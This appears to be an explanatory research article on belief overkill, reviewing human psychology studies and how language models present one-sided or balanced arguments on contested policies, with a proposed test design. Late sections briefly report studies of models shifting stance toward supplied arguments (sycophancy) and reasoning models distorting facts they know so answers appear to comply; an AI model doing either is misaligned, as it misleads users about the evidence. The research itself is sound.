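# Belief overkill and coherence pressure in language models on contested issues

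## Belief overkill in people, and how language models are made

Belief overkill is the tendency to bring all of one's beliefs about an issue into line with a favoured conclusion, so that none of them counts against it. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term in 1976, in a book on how governments misread one another, and illustrated it with the argument over whether to ban nuclear weapons tests. People who wanted a ban tended to believe that testing seriously endangered health, would not improve weapons much, and raised international tension. Opponents of the ban usually denied all three. Jervis pointed out that neither logic nor experience links these questions. The health effects of testing depend on biology, and its military value depends on weapons engineering. One would therefore expect many people to have thought testing both dangerous and militarily useful, and so to have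 faced a real trade-off, but by Jervis's account few did.

The same question arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When people ask them about gun control or the minimum wage, the reply often lists several considerations, which are single reasons or factual claims that bear on the policy, such as its cost or its effect on crime. If every consideration favors the same side, the policy may really be that one-sided, or the reply may be a case of belief overkill.

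Belief overkill is a pattern in what someone believes or writes. Coherence pressure is whatever causes this pattern by drawing separate judgments into closer agreement than the evidence warrants. The term describes behaviour, so a program can show coherence pressure without feeling discomfort at a contradiction. Even in people, psychologists mostly infer it from ratings on a scale.

### Baron's surveys and experiment

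In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009), the psychologist Jonathan Baron extended Jervis's idea from diplomacy to voters. He had noticed that Americans who became Republicans because of the party's stand on abortion seemed to adopt its economic views over time, although opposing abortion has no clear connection with opposing taxes on the rich. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, asked a few of the same questions in 1972 and 2004, and Baron compared the correlations between answers in those two years. A positive number in the table means that conservative answers to two questions tended to go together, or that a conservative answer tended to go with Republican affiliation.

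| Pair of answers | 1972 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion and party | −0.050 | 0.192 |
| Abortion and government job guarantees | −0.025 | 0.119 |
| Abortion and government health insurance | 0.063 | 0.101 |
| Health insurance and party | 0.195 | 0.374 |
| Job guarantees and party | 0.206 | 0.463 |
| Health insurance and job guarantees | 0.331 | 0.497 |

In 1972 a person's view on abortion predicted almost nothing about their party or economic views. By 2004 it slightly predicted both, though the rise for health insurance was not statistically significant. Baron thinks opponents of abortion joined the Republicans and then adopted positions on issues about which they would otherwise have been neutral. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because different people answered in the two years. Voters changing party to match their view on abortion would raise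 the figures in the first row of the table but not the second, so party-switching alone doesn't explain the figures. Another possible explanation is that younger voters grew up with a different combination of opinions.

Baron ran an experiment with imaginary candidates to observe the process as it happens. Shortly after the 2004 election, 171 members of a paid online panel filled in a 36-page questionnaire. Each page described two candidates for national office who differed on one moral issue (such as abortion, creationism in schools or stem-cell research) and one non-moral issue (such as income tax, fuel efficiency or the Kyoto climate protocol). The questionnaire paired each of six moral issues with each of six non-moral ones, and every participant saw all 36 pairs in random order. One candidate always took the conservative side of the moral issue and the liberal side of the other, and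 the opponent did the reverse. For example, on one page Candidate 1 wanted a constitutional amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and higher taxes on high incomes to reduce the deficit, while Candidate 2 opposed both.

Participants then answered three questions on five-point scales. They said which candidate they preferred and, separately for each issue, which candidate it favoured. They were instructed to assume that the two candidates were equally acceptable on everything else. The candidates were invented, so participants had no prior loyalty to them and had to form any preference from a couple of sentences.

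If belief overkill was at work, people's judgments of a candidate on one issue would affect their judgments of that candidate on others. Someone who liked Candidate 1 for the marriage amendment would begin to see that candidate's tax position as a point in favour too, even if they counted the same position against other candidates on other pages.

Correlating the two issue ratings on each page would be a poor test, because people working through a long questionnaire tend to repeat their last answer, and repetition alone would produce a correlation. Baron therefore took the predictor from the other pages. Let m(i, j) be a person's rating of moral issue i on the page that pairs it with non-moral issue j, and n(i, j) their rating of the non-moral issue on that page, both from −2 to 2. To predict n(i, j), Baron left out m(i, j) and combined the person's five ratings m(i, k) of the same moral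 issue on the pages that paired it with another non-moral issue k. This kept a careless repeat on one page from affecting the predictor for that page. The statistical model also allowed people and issues to differ in their typical ratings and in how strongly they showed the effect, so a positive result had to hold up across both.

For each one-point change in a person's attitude to the moral issue, their rating of the non-moral position moved by 0.094 of a point (p = 0.0011). In the opposite direction, the coefficient was 0.011, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0507). Baron describes the two results together as a strong case for a small effect, but draws no conclusion from the difference between them because the two sets of issues weren't matched for importance.

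Outright reversals, in which a participant rated a position the opposite way from how they rated it elsewhere, made up less than 6% of judgments. But when a participant strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals were in that candidate's favour.

Baron designed each page so that a participant who followed either party's line would judge one issue to favour each candidate. Participants gave such conflicting judgments on only about a third of pages. Belief overkill need not explain all of that shortfall, because a person may be neutral on one of the issues, or may hold a mixture of views that happens to match one candidate. (Baron, who voted Democratic in 2000 and 2004, also favoured free trade and school vouchers.) The variation between participants is harder to explain this way. Some never reported a conflict, while others reported one on every page. A quarter of participants reported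 conflict on 7% of pages or fewer, and another quarter on 56% or more. Those who reported less conflict also showed more belief overkill. The raw correlation was weak (−0.15), and the link became clearly significant only after Baron controlled for response speed, because fast respondents were more inclined to give both issues similar ratings.

So the average effect in this experiment was small, partly because many people do not do this at all, or hold views too firm for a hypothetical candidate to change. Anyone comparing language models with people should keep that baseline in mind.

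It is less certain why they bent, though Baron leans toward self-deception. For example, an opponent of abortion who likes a candidate but is uneasy about that candidate's plan to raise taxes looks for reasons to raise them, finds some, and then treats those reasons as if they had come from an impartial search. Another possibility is that people think of citizenship as persuading others, and assume that a case is most persuasive when all its arguments favor one side. The participants had nobody to persuade, which counts somewhat against this second explanation in their case, but Baron did not design the experiment to separate the two. The habit of advocacy may still be relevant to language models, which learn from a great deal of writing by advocates.

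### Related findings in people

Beliefs about the death penalty closely parallel those about the test ban. People who think execution inherently immoral also tend to think that it fails to deter murder, and people who think it just retribution tend to think that it deters. Baron cites this pattern from work by Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross. People can arrive at such a set of beliefs by judging evidence by its conclusion, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had 48 Stanford students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read the same two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The students rated how well the researchers had done their work on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other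 −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The students were not typical, because the experimenters had picked them from a larger class for strong opinions that already matched their beliefs about deterrence.

The students also reported that reading the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme, but this finding has held up less well. It relied on the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. Later experimenters who measured attitudes before and after found that views did not, on average, move further apart. When researchers randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both camps shifted in the direction of what they had read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent. People can apparently judge a study more harshly because they dislike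 it and still learn something from it.

A different line of research asks when the lining-up takes place. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, put it after the decision, when people have committed themselves and want to feel that they chose well. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested whether it starts sooner. They gave 50 students a libel case in which a software company, Quest, was suing an investor whose gloomy message on an internet bulletin board had come shortly before its collapse. The parties disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, what had motivated the investor, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Each student gave opinions on these points three times:

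- before hearing of the case, through questions that raised the same points about other companies and people;
- after reading it, but under instructions to hold off deciding because another judge was about to rule on a similar dispute;
- after giving a verdict.

At the start, a student's opinion on one point predicted almost nothing about their opinions on the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers moves together and has a maximum of 1, was −0.25. By the second round, before any verdict, it had reached 0.74, and it rose only to 0.80 after the verdict. In further experiments, students who expected only to memorise the case, or to explain it to someone else, showed a similar increase. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, because a well-founded warning makes a public-spirited motive more likely. But the investor's motive has no obvious bearing on whether the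 internet resembles a telephone.

Simon and colleagues explain such coherence shifts with a model called constraint satisfaction. Each argument and each possible verdict is a node in a network. Nodes that fit together strengthen one another, rivals weaken one another, and influence runs along every link in both directions until the network settles. The arguments therefore affect the verdict, and the emerging verdict affects the strength of the arguments, including those that did not contribute to its early lead. An earlier experiment with the same case supports this. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon changed the information bearing on one point, and students' assessments of the other points shifted too, even when those points had little or no connection to it.

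The effect also appears in personal choices, though it is weaker. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to choose between two job offers, one of which was in a lively part of town. The location swayed most of the choices, but students also came to rate the other features of the job they picked, such as its office or its commute, more favourably than they had before seeing the offers. Alpha rose from −0.22 to 0.48, well below the figures in the libel case. The experimenters suggest that judgments can shift more in legal arguments because these are more abstract and ambiguous, whereas a higher salary is clearly better than a lower one. Disputes over policy look more like the libel case in this respect.

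A general feeling of like or dislike can have a similar effect, even when people aren't making a decision. People tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial, although in reality risk and benefit probably rise together to some extent, because societies tend to forbid activities that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, from pesticides to roller blades. About half the students had roughly five seconds per item. The correlations between risk and benefit ratings, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was 0.07 without the limit and −0.71 with it.

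Paul Slovic, one of the paper's authors, had earlier found with Alhakami that people who like an activity tend to judge it both safe and beneficial. The team's explanation is that people use an "affect heuristic", basing both ratings on an overall good or bad feeling, and rely on it more when they have no time to reason. The groups were small, and correlations within each student's own ratings showed a smaller difference (−0.33 without time pressure, −0.45 with it). In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to change how favourably they saw a technology such as nuclear power, and their ratings of risk and benefit moved accordingly. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two well-powered studies, again found a strong negative relationship between the two ratings across three technologies.

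Survey research suggests that the public's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined what political scientists call constraint, which is how far a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. He correlated answers on issues such as federal aid to education and federal housing, and compared ordinary voters with people running for Congress in 1958. Constraint was low among the voters and a good deal higher among the candidates. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because the candidates often answered differently worded questions. Single survey questions also measure opinion with a lot of noise, which lowers any correlation (a point Baron makes about the figures for 1972 and 2004). But the broad picture has remained central to the study of public opinion.

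Converse and Jervis can both be right, because constraint concerns positions on separate issues, such as taxes and abortion, while the test-ban example concerns separate considerations about a single policy. A voter can hold an unpredictable mix of positions and still believe, about each one, that every argument supports it. Baron's candidates fall in between, because one choice ties unrelated issues together. A questionnaire covering many issues can therefore measure constraint in a language model while revealing little about how the model weighs the costs and benefits of any one policy.

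### How language models are made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. To write, it picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the passage, and repeats. The text it predicts from is called its context, which includes the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and everything the model has written so far in its reply.

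Once a language model has written that a policy will reduce crime, it predicts the rest of its answer partly from that sentence. In much human writing, an opening like that is followed by more arguments for the same side, so the model may continue in the same way, which would be a form of coherence pressure. Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually do this.

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web and books, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result, called a base model, continues documents. It has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. It also has no settled political side, and will continue a trade-union leaflet or an editorial against unions in the voice of the original. But it can learn patterns in who says what.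 If writers who call nuclear testing dangerous usually also call it useless, a model that predicts text well will learn to put the two claims together, whether or not either is true.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into the assistant that people use, which researchers call an instruction-tuned model. Developers usually start by having the model imitate example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, the model writes several answers to the same question, and people mark which they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to predict how people would rate a new answer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

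The raters' tastes therefore influence the model indirectly. Their effect on belief overkill is hard to predict. They could make the model's answers more one-sided if raters like a confident, well-organised case, or less so if raters like to see both sides acknowledged. The company's written guidelines can also push the model in either direction.

Users and researchers can also change a model's answers without further training by changing the context. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio. The description makes some continuations more probable without changing the model's internal numbers. Social scientists have used large batches of such prompts to simulate survey respondents. A model that has learned which opinions usually occur together may then produce simulated Republicans and Democrats whose views fit together more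 neatly than those of the loosely constrained voters Converse described.

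## When one-sided argument is a mistake, and how it would show in a language model

To call a one-sided answer belief overkill, one needs some idea of how often the considerations on a real policy ought to agree.

### Why policy debates should usually look mixed

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the basic argument in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007). The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could sell products the government otherwise bans. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest mother of five with little education would buy a quack's sulfuric acid drink for her arthritis and die. Some people took this as an argument for regulation, but he meant it only as a prediction that both sides should accept. Someone can expect the death and still want the shops because they think regulators abuse their power or adults should be free to choose.

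A question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, has one true answer. Strong evidence for a claim is much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, so most of the strong evidence should support the true answer. A policy, by contrast, has many consequences, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should all be good.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert explains the difference by asking what causes the evidence. Natural selection, if it happened, caused the fossils of extinct species, the fit between animals and their food, and much else. Because these observations share a cause, someone who has found a few of them should expect the next one to support natural selection too. A policy being right does not cause the arguments for it in this way. Suppose that legalising marijuana is right overall. Arrests fall because possession is no longer a crime,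 tax revenue rises because shops sell the drug openly, and road deaths may rise because more people drive while stoned. The fall in arrests is no reason to expect safer roads. If five considerations are independent, and each is equally likely to favour either side, all five will favour the same side only one time in sixteen.

The argument therefore depends on how independent the considerations are. In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden defines two beliefs as orthogonal, or logically unrelated, if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on each, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), so learning that B is true does not change the probability of A. The health and military questions in Jervis's test-ban example fit this definition well.

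### When considerations can agree for good reasons

Several considerations may depend on one fact. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi imagines an engineer who believes that gravity on the moon is 2.62 m/s² when it is 1.62. All her calculations for the landing will be wrong, and nobody would find that suspicious. Similarly, if employers hardly cut jobs when the minimum wage rises, then a rise will probably reduce poverty and also save the government money on benefits. An answer that lists all three as points in favour may be correct, though it has in effect counted one finding three times. A reader can check such an answer by asking whether the shared fact really bears on each consideration.

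A shared value might also make considerations favor the same side, but a value can determine only how much a consequence matters, not whether it will happen. Someone who thinks execution is inherently immoral may give deterrence no weight, but that is no reason to believe that execution fails to deter. Yudkowsky describes two ways to escape the discomfort in the case of the shops. One can deny that anyone will die, or decide that a person who ignores a clear warning label deserves what follows. If the second were a moral truth, the death would not count against the shops. The principle is more convincing when the person also applies it to products they would like to ban.

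Joshi tests the shared-value reply on whole sets of political positions, and argues that caring more about the worst off would not by itself explain why liberals favour a higher minimum wage, affirmative action and a relaxed attitude to illegal immigration. Someone could hold this value and take the conservative side on all three. Minimum wages may cost unskilled workers their jobs, and admissions preferences may harm the students they are meant to help. A country that limits immigration could do more good by reserving places for people from Ethiopia than by accepting people from much richer Mexico. Joshi does not endorse these claims, but uses them to show that the value leads to a position only in combination with empirical beliefs, and that those beliefs are largely unrelated.

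Joshi concedes that religion plausibly links opposition to abortion with opposition to same-sex marriage. But a defender of one party who finds a separate principle behind each group of issues still has to explain why that party is right about all the principles. Joshi considers the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations the most promising candidate. It holds that liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Joshi worries that the supporting questionnaire is circular because it measures sanctity partly by asking whether chastity is an important virtue, which social conservatives already believe.

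Hedden objects to this suspicion, arguing that people may cluster around a set of opinions simply because the opinions are true. If many people think independently about seven unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any one right, only 2.8% of them will get all seven right, but this will still be the most common set of answers. Any particular set with one mistake will be given by 1.9% of people, and 0.16% will get all seven wrong. Hedden supposes that other clusters form when people copy an opinion leader, and concludes that belonging to a cluster should raise one's confidence.

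The model is valid, but it justifies a one-sided chatbot less than it might appear to. It assumes independent thinkers, whereas a language model has learned from both people who thought independently and people who copied others. It also concerns positions on different issues. When the facts about a single policy are mixed, someone who correctly answers seven factual questions about it will have some answers that favor the policy and some that count against it.

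Some policies may be better on every count, but Gregory Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* explains why this should be surprising. In its example, Oliver believes that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, then concludes that it is also the best way to improve human welfare. Even if the two goals are somewhat correlated, the best option for one will rarely be the best for the other. Doing extremely well on one goal often involves sacrifices on the other, and when there are many good candidates, chance alone will usually put a different one first.

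The surprise is smaller when there are few options. If Oliver had to choose between funding the opera and punching people in the face, the opera would win on most counts. Public policy questions are often similar, with a choice between one proposal and the status quo. It's much easier for a proposal to beat the status quo on four counts than to beat every alternative on all four. Lewis also finds modest claims less suspicious. It's easy to believe that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and for health, and worse for taste, but harder to believe that it is best for all four.

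Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of treating the midpoint between two popular positions as wisdom. A policy can have lopsided costs or benefits, and if none did, nobody could ever choose between policies. So an answer can strongly recommend a policy without belief overkill, as long as it includes the policy's real costs. Inventing a respectable case for the other side would be false balance.

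### How debate filters out the easy cases

The policies people argue about aren't a random sample. Hedden points out that American liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal, that interracial marriage should be legal and that the United States should not launch a nuclear attack on Britain. Because they agree, nobody thinks of these as political issues. An invented example shows how strongly agreement could affect which policies people debate. Suppose we judge 100 possible policies as good or bad on two independent counts, such as cost and effect on crime, and a quarter fall into each of the four combinations. Society quickly adopts or rejects 80% of the policies that are good on both counts or bad on both, and goes on debating all the others.

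| Policies | At the start | Still in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Good on both counts | 25 | 5 |
| Bad on both counts | 25 | 5 |
| Good on cost only | 25 | 25 |
| Good on crime only | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

At the start, the two counts agree for half of the policies. Among those still in debate, they agree for only 10 out of 60, or 17%. The correlation between the counts falls from zero to −0.67, so learning that a policy still in debate does well on one count is a reason to expect it to do badly on the other. The filter also reduces agreement between considerations that share a value or a fact. If the counts agreed for 80 of the original 100 policies, the same filter would leave 16 of those and all 20 of the mixed ones, and agreement would fall from 80% to 44%.

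Real filters are less reliable than this. An industry that profits from a bad policy can sustain it, and voters may disagree about what a policy does as well as about whether its effects are good. Belief overkill could also keep an easy question contested, if each side denies the plain benefits of the other's proposal. Still, researchers who study political opinions in language models usually ask about issues such as abortion, guns and taxes because people disagree about them. An answer that gives only considerations in favour of one position deserves more suspicion on these issues than on whether to treat drinking water. A fair test should also include some settled questions, so that a model gets no credit for inventing doubts.

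### Alignment, constraint and movement

Belief overkill concerns how considerations line up within one issue, such as whether a model that supports a gun law also thinks the law is cheap, effective and popular with the police. A researcher could measure it by collecting the model's judgment on each consideration and comparing the pattern with what the evidence supports. Since nobody knows exactly what the evidence supports on a contested issue, it is easier to change one consideration and see whether the model's judgment of an unrelated one shifts with it.

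Researchers measure constraint across issues with correlations, as Converse did. Joshi reports a survey in which 406 paid online participants responded to nine political statements. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.441 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans, and support for a carbon tax correlated at 0.381 with support for same-sex marriage. For comparison, the height and weight of male college students correlate at about 0.4. A single dimension, roughly left to right, accounted for 44.2% of the variation in the nine answers.

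Measuring these correlations requires many respondents who differ from one another. A language model that always gives the same answers provides no variation to correlate, so researchers have to compare different models, simulate many people with persona prompts, or change one thing and see whether other answers shift. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) takes the last approach. It conditions models to accept or reject a moral value, such as utilitarianism, and then gives them the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on economic and social scales. Any shift would show which positions a model associates with a value. The quiz cannot show whether the value really supports those positions, which is the question Joshi raises.

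Movement after a commitment is a change in one judgment over time. To measure it, researchers must either record the judgment before and after the commitment or randomly assign models to different commitments. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on a neutral topic, and then rated him. The difference in ratings between the groups measures the movement. Movement could occur without belief overkill if a model became more favourable to a policy after defending it but still described its costs accurately. A model's considerations could also all be aligned from the start, with no movement afterwards.

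A lean to the left or right establishes none of these. A model may support a higher minimum wage while agreeing that it would cost some jobs. A lean on many issues does not establish constraint either. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer to each question with a probability of 90%, independently of its other answers. It would take the liberal side on both of any two issues 81% of the time, but its answers to them would be uncorrelated. Its response variance, which some researchers use to compare models with partisans, would also be low.

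A model's political lean can be hard to determine. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that overall scores hide large differences between topics, and that even the most moderate models take strongly partisan positions on some of them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the same models on an abstract Swiss policy questionnaire and on concrete Swiss referendum questions, and found them progressive on the first but centrist on the second.

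### What could cause it in a model

The simplest explanation is that models copy the correlations in their training text. Advocates write most of the prose about gun control, and they seldom mention the drawbacks of their own proposals. If this explanation is right, base models should already show the pattern. It should also persist when a researcher asks about each consideration in a separate context, because the association is stored in the model's weights. It should be weaker for an invented policy that no one has argued about.

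Some related evidence covers models' positions, but not the considerations behind them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, all leaned the same way on policy issues and differed only in how strongly. The base models studied gave a rather weak signal, which the paper attributes to their inability to follow instructions.

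If the alignment instead comes from a model conditioning on its own earlier words, it should increase over the course of an answer and mostly disappear when each question has its own context. Making the model start with an argument for the other side should make its later arguments favor that side too. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that supporting or refuting arguments in the context pulled a model's stance toward them, and that counterarguments could reverse its initial stance. Those arguments came from outside the model, and the paper interprets the shift as a degree of sycophancy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the argument the same and varying only whether the context attributes it to the user or to the model.

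One hypothesis is that training on human feedback rewards confident, tidy answers. Baron gives some reason to take this seriously, suggesting that some people think better thinkers are more certain and feel no conflict. But Baron also thinks many people may find a writer more persuasive for acknowledging the other side. If the hypothesis is right, alignment should be greater in an instruction-tuned model than in its base model, and perhaps in written advice than in numerical ratings.

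Confidence and one-sidedness need separate measures here, because a confident sentence can acknowledge a drawback, as in "This tax will eliminate jobs, and the government should impose it anyway." *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers two suitable 1-to-5 scales, one for confident assertion and one for hedging and trade-offs. A trade-off earns full credit only if the text presents it as real and not merely to attack the other side.

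*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) offers a looser parallel. It gave models constraints that no truthful answer could meet. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, distorted facts they could demonstrably state correctly, so that their answers appeared to comply. A request for a clear recommendation might act as a mild constraint of this kind, although an honest recommendation is always possible.

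Post-training can also teach a model to present both sides, which would counteract the other causes. This habit should appear whenever the model recognises a topic as controversial, even if the evidence on some point is lopsided. It could also hide belief overkill. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a classifier that sorts answers by stance into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". An answer could count as "both" because it reports what opponents believe, even if the same model rejects each of their claims when asked directly. And if feedback rewards tidy cases while guidelines reward balance, the two effects could cancel out. A comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version might then show no change, even though both had affected the model substantially.

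### A direct test

Baron's experiment is a good starting point for separating these causes because it took the participants' attitudes from their own answers and did not require the experimenter to know which policies are right. With a language model, an experimenter can ask each of Baron's three questions about a pair of candidates (which one the participant prefers, and which one each issue favours) in a fresh context that contains only the description of the candidates. The model then has no previous answer to repeat, and it cannot adjust its view of a candidate's tax policy to fit a preference it has just written down.

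Fatigue doesn't limit a test of a language model, so the design can be larger than Baron's. Adding the combinations he left out, in which a candidate is conservative or liberal on both issues, would double the pages from 36 to 72. Each tax position would then appear with a marriage position the model favors and with one it opposes. Each page has three questions, each asked in its own context, and is shown twice to swap the order of the candidates, so a full run takes 432 contexts.

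Let r⁺(i, j) be the model's rating, from −2 to 2, of how far a position on issue j favours a candidate who takes the model's preferred side on issue i. Let r⁻(i, j) be its rating of the same position when the candidate takes the other side on issue i. The effect of belief overkill is the average of r⁺(i, j) − r⁻(i, j) over all pairs. If the issues are unrelated and the model judges each on its merits, this average should be close to zero. Baron's larger coefficient, 0.094 of a point for each one-point change in attitude, gives a rough human benchmark. At that rate, a change from strong dislike to strong approval on the moral issue would raise the other rating by about 0.4 of a point.

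Researchers could then repeat the test with all three questions in one context. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade written work, similarly compares judging one criterion at a time with reading the whole list of criteria at once. It treats separate judgments as primary to avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the rating of each quality. In the political test, any extra alignment between answers in the shared context would come from the model's earlier answers. Any alignment that remained in the fresh contexts would need another explanation, and comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would help to find it.

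Baron's count of conflicting judgments could also be more informative with a language model. A researcher can ask the model about each of the twelve issues separately, without mentioning candidates, and work out how many conflicts its answers imply. If they imply conflicts on 40 of the 72 pages but the model reports conflicts on only 25, the shortfall is a second measure of belief overkill.

Several things could distort the result. A model may infer from a candidate's support for a marriage amendment that the candidate is a Republican, and then reasonably guess the details of the tax plan, so the description should give enough detail about the plan to leave little to guess. The wording of the prompt also matters. *MillStone* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that models' answers tend to follow a judgment that the prompt contains or implies. An assistant may also refuse to prefer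 any candidate, or answer "neutral" every time, which would look like an absence of belief overkill. The probabilities the model gives to each point on the scale would reveal smaller differences.

Repeated answers from one model make the estimate for that model more precise, but they are not equivalent to answers from 171 people. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models.

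Candidates combine separate issues, so a further version of the test should stay within a single policy. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) has most of the materials for this. It presents models with five kinds of economic policy, including trade and taxation, and attaches forecasts for seven outcomes, such as growth, inequality and public debt, each set to higher or lower. It tests which outcomes drive a model's evaluation. A test for belief overkill would instead ask the model how credible or how serious one forecast is, while varying the others. If the model rated a warning about public debt as less credible whenever inequality was forecast to fall, it would be showing the belief overkill that Jervis described.

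Nobody appears to have run Baron's design on a language model. Ten searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026, for terms including belief overkill, the halo effect, the affect heuristic, motivated reasoning and candidate experiments, found no such study, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

The closest existing studies test for halo effects outside politics. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks models to rate one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale, with or without a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, compares the halo effect in models' marks with that in trained human raters' marks. The asset test is close to the experiment needed to answer Baron's question, but it uses a product's features instead of a politician's positions. Models' training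 data probably contains far less partisan writing about product features than about politics, so a result in either direction might not apply to gun control.

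## What analyses of models' written answers show

Without a version of Baron's experiment for language models, the closest evidence comes from models' written answers to direct questions about contested policies. In May 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT whether free trade is preferable to tariffs for the United States. It replied that it had no personal opinions, then gave only arguments for free trade, such as lower prices, more competition and more efficient businesses.

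*AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) presented this answer as an extreme case. The researchers tested six OpenAI models and Microsoft's Bing AI on about 2,800 questions from Kialo, a debate website where people add arguments for and against a claim. Older models often answered with a plain yes or no. ChatGPT did this much less often, so the researchers needed another way to detect whether it favored one side.

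ChatGPT's answers followed a template, with sentences that began "Some argue that" or "Others argue that", so the researchers used text-matching rules to split each answer into separate arguments. They then asked ChatGPT to classify each argument as economically left, economically right or unclear. For social questions, the options were libertarian, authoritarian or unclear. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, ChatGPT's label was correct for 97% of the arguments it had classified as economically left or right, but for only 79% of those it had classified as authoritarian.

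The economic arguments were split fairly evenly, with 93 on the left and 64 on the right, but the social arguments were mostly libertarian, with 778 libertarian and 96 authoritarian. Even when the original Kialo claim was authoritarian, libertarian arguments outnumbered authoritarian ones by 144 to 41. However, ChatGPT assigned only about a fifth of all the arguments to a side. The totals also don't show how many answers resembled the one on free trade, because ten answers with one argument for each side would produce the same totals as five answers with two arguments for one side and five with two for the other.

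Free trade is an awkward example of belief overkill because most economists prefer it to tariffs, and lower prices and stronger competition both follow from letting in cheaper foreign goods. There could therefore be a good reason that several of ChatGPT's arguments all supported free trade. The answer was still incomplete because it left out the workers who lose their jobs to imports.

The opening disclaimer was a poor sign of balance. *DELPHI* (2023), another early study of controversial questions, counted the phrase "As an AI language model" as acknowledging controversy, and separately measured whether an answer contained opposing views. The free-trade answer would have counted as acknowledging controversy even though it contained no opposing views.

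Ghafouri and colleagues also asked ChatGPT directly for pros and cons, and it usually gave equal numbers of each. But in its answer on abortion rights, it stated the pros as facts and introduced the cons with phrases like "Some people believe". Across all topics, such distancing phrases appeared in 4% of authoritarian arguments and 0.4% of libertarian ones. The difference is small and the model is long obsolete, but the result shows that counting arguments can miss differences in how a model presents them.

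### Balanced answers and definite verdicts

A model may write that a question is debatable and still favour one side when it has to compare the sides. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models the same questions in several roles. The questions included 100 political and social controversies from the website ProCon, such as whether legal protection for immigrants who arrived as children is good for America.

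As answer writers, the models could reason first and then agree, disagree or call the question debatable. For two of the judging roles, one copy of the model wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy either scored the cases separately from 0 to 10 or compared them directly, with a tie allowed. In the fourth role, a copy judged a three-round debate between two other copies. The table gives the percentage of neutral results on the ProCon questions, counting equal scores and ties as neutral.

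| Model | Writing an answer | Scoring each case separately | Comparing the two cases | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 18 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 23 | 18 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 32 | 0.3 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 26 | 0.3 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 30 | 13 | 38 |

The first column probably overstates how neutral the models are in ordinary use, because the prompt offered neutrality as an option. When the researchers removed that option, GPT-4o's neutral answers on the ProCon questions fell from 94% to 78%. On a set of questions that websites disagree about, such as whether Adam and Eve really existed, they fell from 85% to 31%.

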